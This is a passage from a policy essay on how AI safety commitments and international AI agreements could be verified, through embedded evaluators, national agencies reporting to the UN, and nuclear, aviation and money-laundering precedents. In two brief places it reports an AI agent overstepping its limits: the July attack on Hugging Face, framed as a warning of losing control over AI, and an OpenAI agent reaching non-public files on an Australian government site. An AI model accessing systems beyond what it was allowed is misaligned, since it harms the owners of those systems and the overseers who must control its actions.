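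OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

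These terms fall short of employee-like access. Most employees can speak to a colleague without asking permission, and can repeat what the colleague told them without first getting a formal statement from the company. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge.

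### Did OpenAI dismiss staff for talking to evaluators?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it.

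OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company described a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

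OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the employees have an interest in their own version, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute could still make evaluators' work harder. They rely on employees to tell them which records matter, and an engineer who believes a colleague lost his job for talking to METR may keep quiet. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors. A public inspector with legal powers could go further and require engineers to answer questions.

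### What could evaluators not offer a rival state?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and METR reported no violations at Anthropic. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on the report. An American company chose the evaluators, who mostly want to know whether its models are dangerous. People who review a chapter on weapons, or misbehaviour in one training run, don't count the chips at every data centre. The evaluators' agreements don't cover any Chinese company either, so the American government would learn nothing about China in return.

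The American government could also run a secret project somewhere else, or order a company to keep evaluators away from classified work. An evaluator who noticed might not be free to mention it. Unscheduled inspections don't automatically solve this problem, since inspectors need some idea of where to go, but a treaty could let them demand entry to an undeclared site.

A report of violations would be more persuasive abroad than a report of compliance. If METR published evidence that Anthropic had exceeded a limit, Beijing could reasonably believe it, because the company would have preferred to keep it quiet. Embedded evaluators might therefore give a rival some warning of violations at their host companies, but little proof of compliance. Whole-Lab Inspection would instead place the rival's own inspectors inside the companies, where they could judge for themselves, but this would expose the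 companies' work to the rival.

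## Could national agencies that report to the UN do the job instead?

National agencies could do most of the checking of private companies, but their reports alone would not reassure a rival government. Each state would inspect its own developers and send an international body its findings, but not the code, weights or data behind them. Governments already do something similar for nuclear material, aviation and money laundering. No international body can yet demand such reports about AI.

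### How would national inspection with UN reporting work?

An engineer who noticed an oversized training run would report it to her own country's agency, and its inspectors would arrive with a warrant that afternoon. They would read the logs and code, find the forbidden run and fine the company. The agency would then tell the UN body where the run took place, how large it was, how the inspectors established this and what the penalty was. Once a year it would also report how many data centres and chips the country had, how many sites it had visited without notice and how many large runs it had approved. Much of this information would come from the domestic rules Belfield wants, which would require reports on data-centre use and approval before risky projects.

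Companies have good reasons to prefer national agencies, since they can usually sue their own government after a leak but may not be able to sue international inspectors. Governments would not have to admit foreigners who might be spies, and could send staff with security clearances to sites that also do military work.

The main weakness is that a state may shield its own companies. It may want them to beat foreign rivals, depend on them for its own work, or be running the forbidden project itself. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, states that host leading developers are less trusted as verifiers because they could go easy on their own companies or use inspections to spy on rivals.

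Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is breaking a limit on training runs. The state's agency, which would find 80 per cent of violations, reports none. If the rival is sure the agency is honest, its estimate should fall to about 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8)). If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the state would order the agency to hide a violation, its estimate should fall only to 13 per cent. If it is sure the state would do so, its estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

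An honest agency may also be too weak to find much. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the annual budget of the main American testing agency at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. No American federal law requires developers to tell the government about security incidents or dangerous abilities. In China, several departments share oversight, and many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

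The American government sees some models before release but says little about what it finds. An executive order in June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to arrange access for up to 30 days before release. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House has decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as export controls long did for encryption. A national agency could report to the UN in the same way, disclosing its thresholds but not its tests, but the Chinese government would still have little reason to trust a report from an American intelligence agency.

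### Nuclear accounts that inspectors check

The IAEA must use the accounts of nuclear material that national agencies keep, but it must also verify those accounts with its own measurements.

This combination has exposed violations that national accounts had missed. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The government said it had learned of the experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The duty to report brought the violation to light, though the government also knew that inspectors would soon have wider access.

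The IAEA is slow to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By its own account, it drew that conclusion in 2022 for 74 of the 134 countries that had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. It was still evaluating the others, which doesn't mean it suspected them.

Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, created a joint inspection agency in 1991. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants, Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, and the IAEA checks both countries. This precedent is encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, but Brazil and Argentina had already decided to end their rivalry when they created the agency.

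IAEA inspections are weakest in the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, because these countries choose which of their civilian sites the agency may inspect. An AI agreement would most need inspections in the countries with the most advanced AI. Giving those countries the same choice would let them exclude the sites that worry other countries.

### Audits of regulators, not airlines

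The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel. Since 1999 it has audited the government bodies that license airlines, pilots and aircraft. The auditors check, for example, whether a regulator has enough qualified inspectors and acts on their findings. The average country meets roughly 69 per cent of the audit requirements.

A state that departs from an ICAO standard must notify the organisation. Jianyun Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) credits this duty, rather than sanctions, with the near-universal adoption of the standards. Openness probably helps, but the risk of losing access to foreign airports matters too. After ICAO's auditors found serious faults in Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating.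 Thailand overhauled its regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

Such audits can miss a regulator's mistakes, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and other countries largely relied on the result. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The American regulator had scored well above average in ICAO's audit, which assessed its laws, staff and procedures but not its judgment of a particular aircraft. An international body that audited AI regulators could similarly approve an agency that trusted one company too much.

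### Peer review with a blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering. Officials from other countries review each country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It also found that many still struggled to prosecute complex cases and to stop criminals hiding behind anonymous companies. An AI body could also grade laws and their effectiveness separately, since a country might have a good inspection law and never use it.

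FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". An International Monetary Fund working paper estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Governments therefore work hard to get off the list.

Powerful countries have less to fear from a bad review. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but FATF has never put it on the grey list. Its strong results in other areas partly explain this. Banks would also find it hard to avoid the country that issues the dollar, and a listing would put less pressure on the United States than the loss of new flights put on Thailand.

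### Self-reporting without inspections

The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target and requires it to report progress. Experts review the reports, but the committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone. Only 13 of 195 parties submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline. Many others submitted theirs later, and missing the deadline doesn't mean a country will miss its target, but the low number suggests that governments give little weight to a duty that carries no penalty.

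Self-reports are even less informative when a state wants to deceive. The Soviet Union began submitting reports under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987 while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A UN body for AI that could only collect reports could be deceived in the same way.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues adapted the aviation model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new organisation would certify a country if its government enforced the agreed standards on AI developers. National regulators would inspect developers, and the organisation would check the regulators. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

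A national agency's workload would depend on which training runs the standards covered. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, while Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 64 H100 chips would reach the lowest threshold in about four hours, and 10,000 would take nearly 12 days to reach the highest. A small agency might be able to oversee the few companies that could afford the larger run, but not everyone who could afford the smaller one.

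Losing access to markets is a serious threat to a country like Thailand. The threat is weaker against the United States or China, because other countries depend on their software, chips and manufactured goods. An import ban also works poorly against open-weight models, which anyone can download. The European Union already imposes its AI rules on foreign companies that sell there, but Huang argues that the law has not yet influenced other countries as hoped.

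Certification also can't show that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that current tests can't provide that assurance. A national agency could instead certify that a company had followed the rules on training size, security and testing, a narrower claim that others could check.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* questions whether great powers would agree to any of this. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. This history is a strong reason not to expect a treaty soon, but a weaker objection to national inspections, which governments may want for their own protection.

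### What can today's international AI bodies demand?

As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, none of the international bodies that deal with AI has the power to inspect a developer, though some of their members do. For example, the European Commission's AI Office belongs to the international network of AI safety and security institutes, but it inspects under EU law and can't share that power with the network.

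| Body | What it can ask for | Who has to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes, set up in 2024 | Joint tests and shared methods | Nobody; members take part by choice |
| OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct | Companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risks | Nobody; companies volunteer |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Evidence for its yearly report | Nobody |
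| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments' and other participants' views | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel | Alerts about serious incidents | The two governments, which have announced no penalty for silence |
| UN Security Council | Anything a binding resolution requires | Every state, if no permanent member vetoes the resolution |

The network's ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China. Members have tested models together to see whether they get the same results, which would matter a great deal if one country had to accept another's findings. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving such a network the authority to pause development of a model that its auditors judge too risky, but many members currently can't make a company hand over a model.

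About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published the first answers to the OECD's questionnaire in April 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, doesn't check whether the answers are true.

The UN panel has 40 scientists but no investigators. It had to rely on what OpenAI and its invited investigators disclosed about the July attack on Hugging Face. The panel called the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The UN General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

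A new body would need agreement among governments that worry about different things. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation describes how developing countries often see the risks of AI differently from the few countries that lead its development. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. Huang proposes that it begin with a general treaty, add obligations in later protocols, and have authority to monitor compliance in civilian but not military AI. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes other proposals, which would extend the work of existing organisations such as ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union.

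### What did governments agree in autumn 2026?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The Council could legally order inspections, as it did in Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, can each veto a resolution.

The two countries have made more progress with each other. Their officials held talks on AI in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

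On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they did, each would at least understand how the other's agencies reached their findings.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on China's state news agency. The next day Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or how they would apply.

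Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

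The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It came days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they have announced so far lets either country inspect the other's AI developers.

The incident channel may nevertheless create a need for stronger national agencies. As Delo points out, a government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of, and American developers have no federal duty to report one. The White House accord doesn't require them to notify regulators either.

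Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. The Lowy Institute piece, published five days after the Security Council briefing, proposes that countries without leading developers take a larger part in verification, and that Australia build the capacity for it. Australia has no national champion to protect and no advanced AI programme that a rival's secrets could improve. It also has experience with nuclear verification and hosts 160 data centres where researchers could test methods such as monitoring electricity use. Its alliance with the United States would make it less acceptable to Beijing, a drawback discussed in the piece, so a group of countries would make a better verifier than Australia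 alone.

### Which hybrid designs would make national reports more credible?

Foreign observers could accompany national inspectors. They would watch the inspectors choose a site or roll dice to select a job, and confirm that someone had examined it, without reading the code themselves. This would make it hard for a state to fake an inspection. But the observers still couldn't tell whether the inspectors had misread the code or deliberately ignored what they found.

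Alternatively, an international body could visit only when someone doubted a national report. Most companies would never meet a foreign inspector, and governments would have a reason to report carefully. The chemical weapons rule, which lets a visit go ahead unless a large majority stops it, would suit this design better than the veto in Scher and colleagues' draft. Since any visit would come some time after the report, developers would need to file fingerprints of their records in advance.

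Countries that suffer damage could be among those entitled to request an inspection. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics website, according to Biometric Update. A review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. Under a purely national system, Australia would depend on the American agency to investigate an American company.

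A third possibility is for international inspectors to recheck a random sample of sites, like the second measurements that kept auditors honest in Gujarat. If a national agency falsely clears four of its country's 80 data centres and the international team revisits ten at random, the team has a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the four. If the agency protects the same sites for three years and the team draws a new sample each year, the chance rises to about 81 per cent. If the agency protects only one site, the chance over three years is about 33 per cent. Either figure could worry a government that would lose a great deal if it were caught lying.

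| Design | Problem it eases | Who sees the code? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| National inspections with reports to the UN | Leaks to rivals; small companies' fear of foreign visits | The company's own government | Whether the government tells the truth |
| Foreign observers beside national inspectors | Invented or carelessly chosen inspections | The company's own government | Whether the inspectors judged the code honestly |
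| International visits after a doubted report | False reports, if someone has grounds for doubt | Foreigners, rarely | Who decides, and what happens to evidence in the meantime |
| Random international rechecks | False reports that nobody suspects | Foreigners, at a few sites | Single violations |
| Inspectors from countries without leading developers | Fear of spying and favouritism | Nationals of third countries | Their alliances and lack of expertise |

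Governments could combine these designs. The United States and China could each send the international body a yearly report, fingerprints of the records behind it and a list of data centres. Observers from third countries could attend some national inspections. Doubts about a report could lead to a visit under managed access.

A secret government project could escape all of these checks, because the national agency would leave the project's data centre off the list. To find it, the international body would need the chip counts and tip-offs that other proposals rely on, and the right to visit sites that the agency has not reported.
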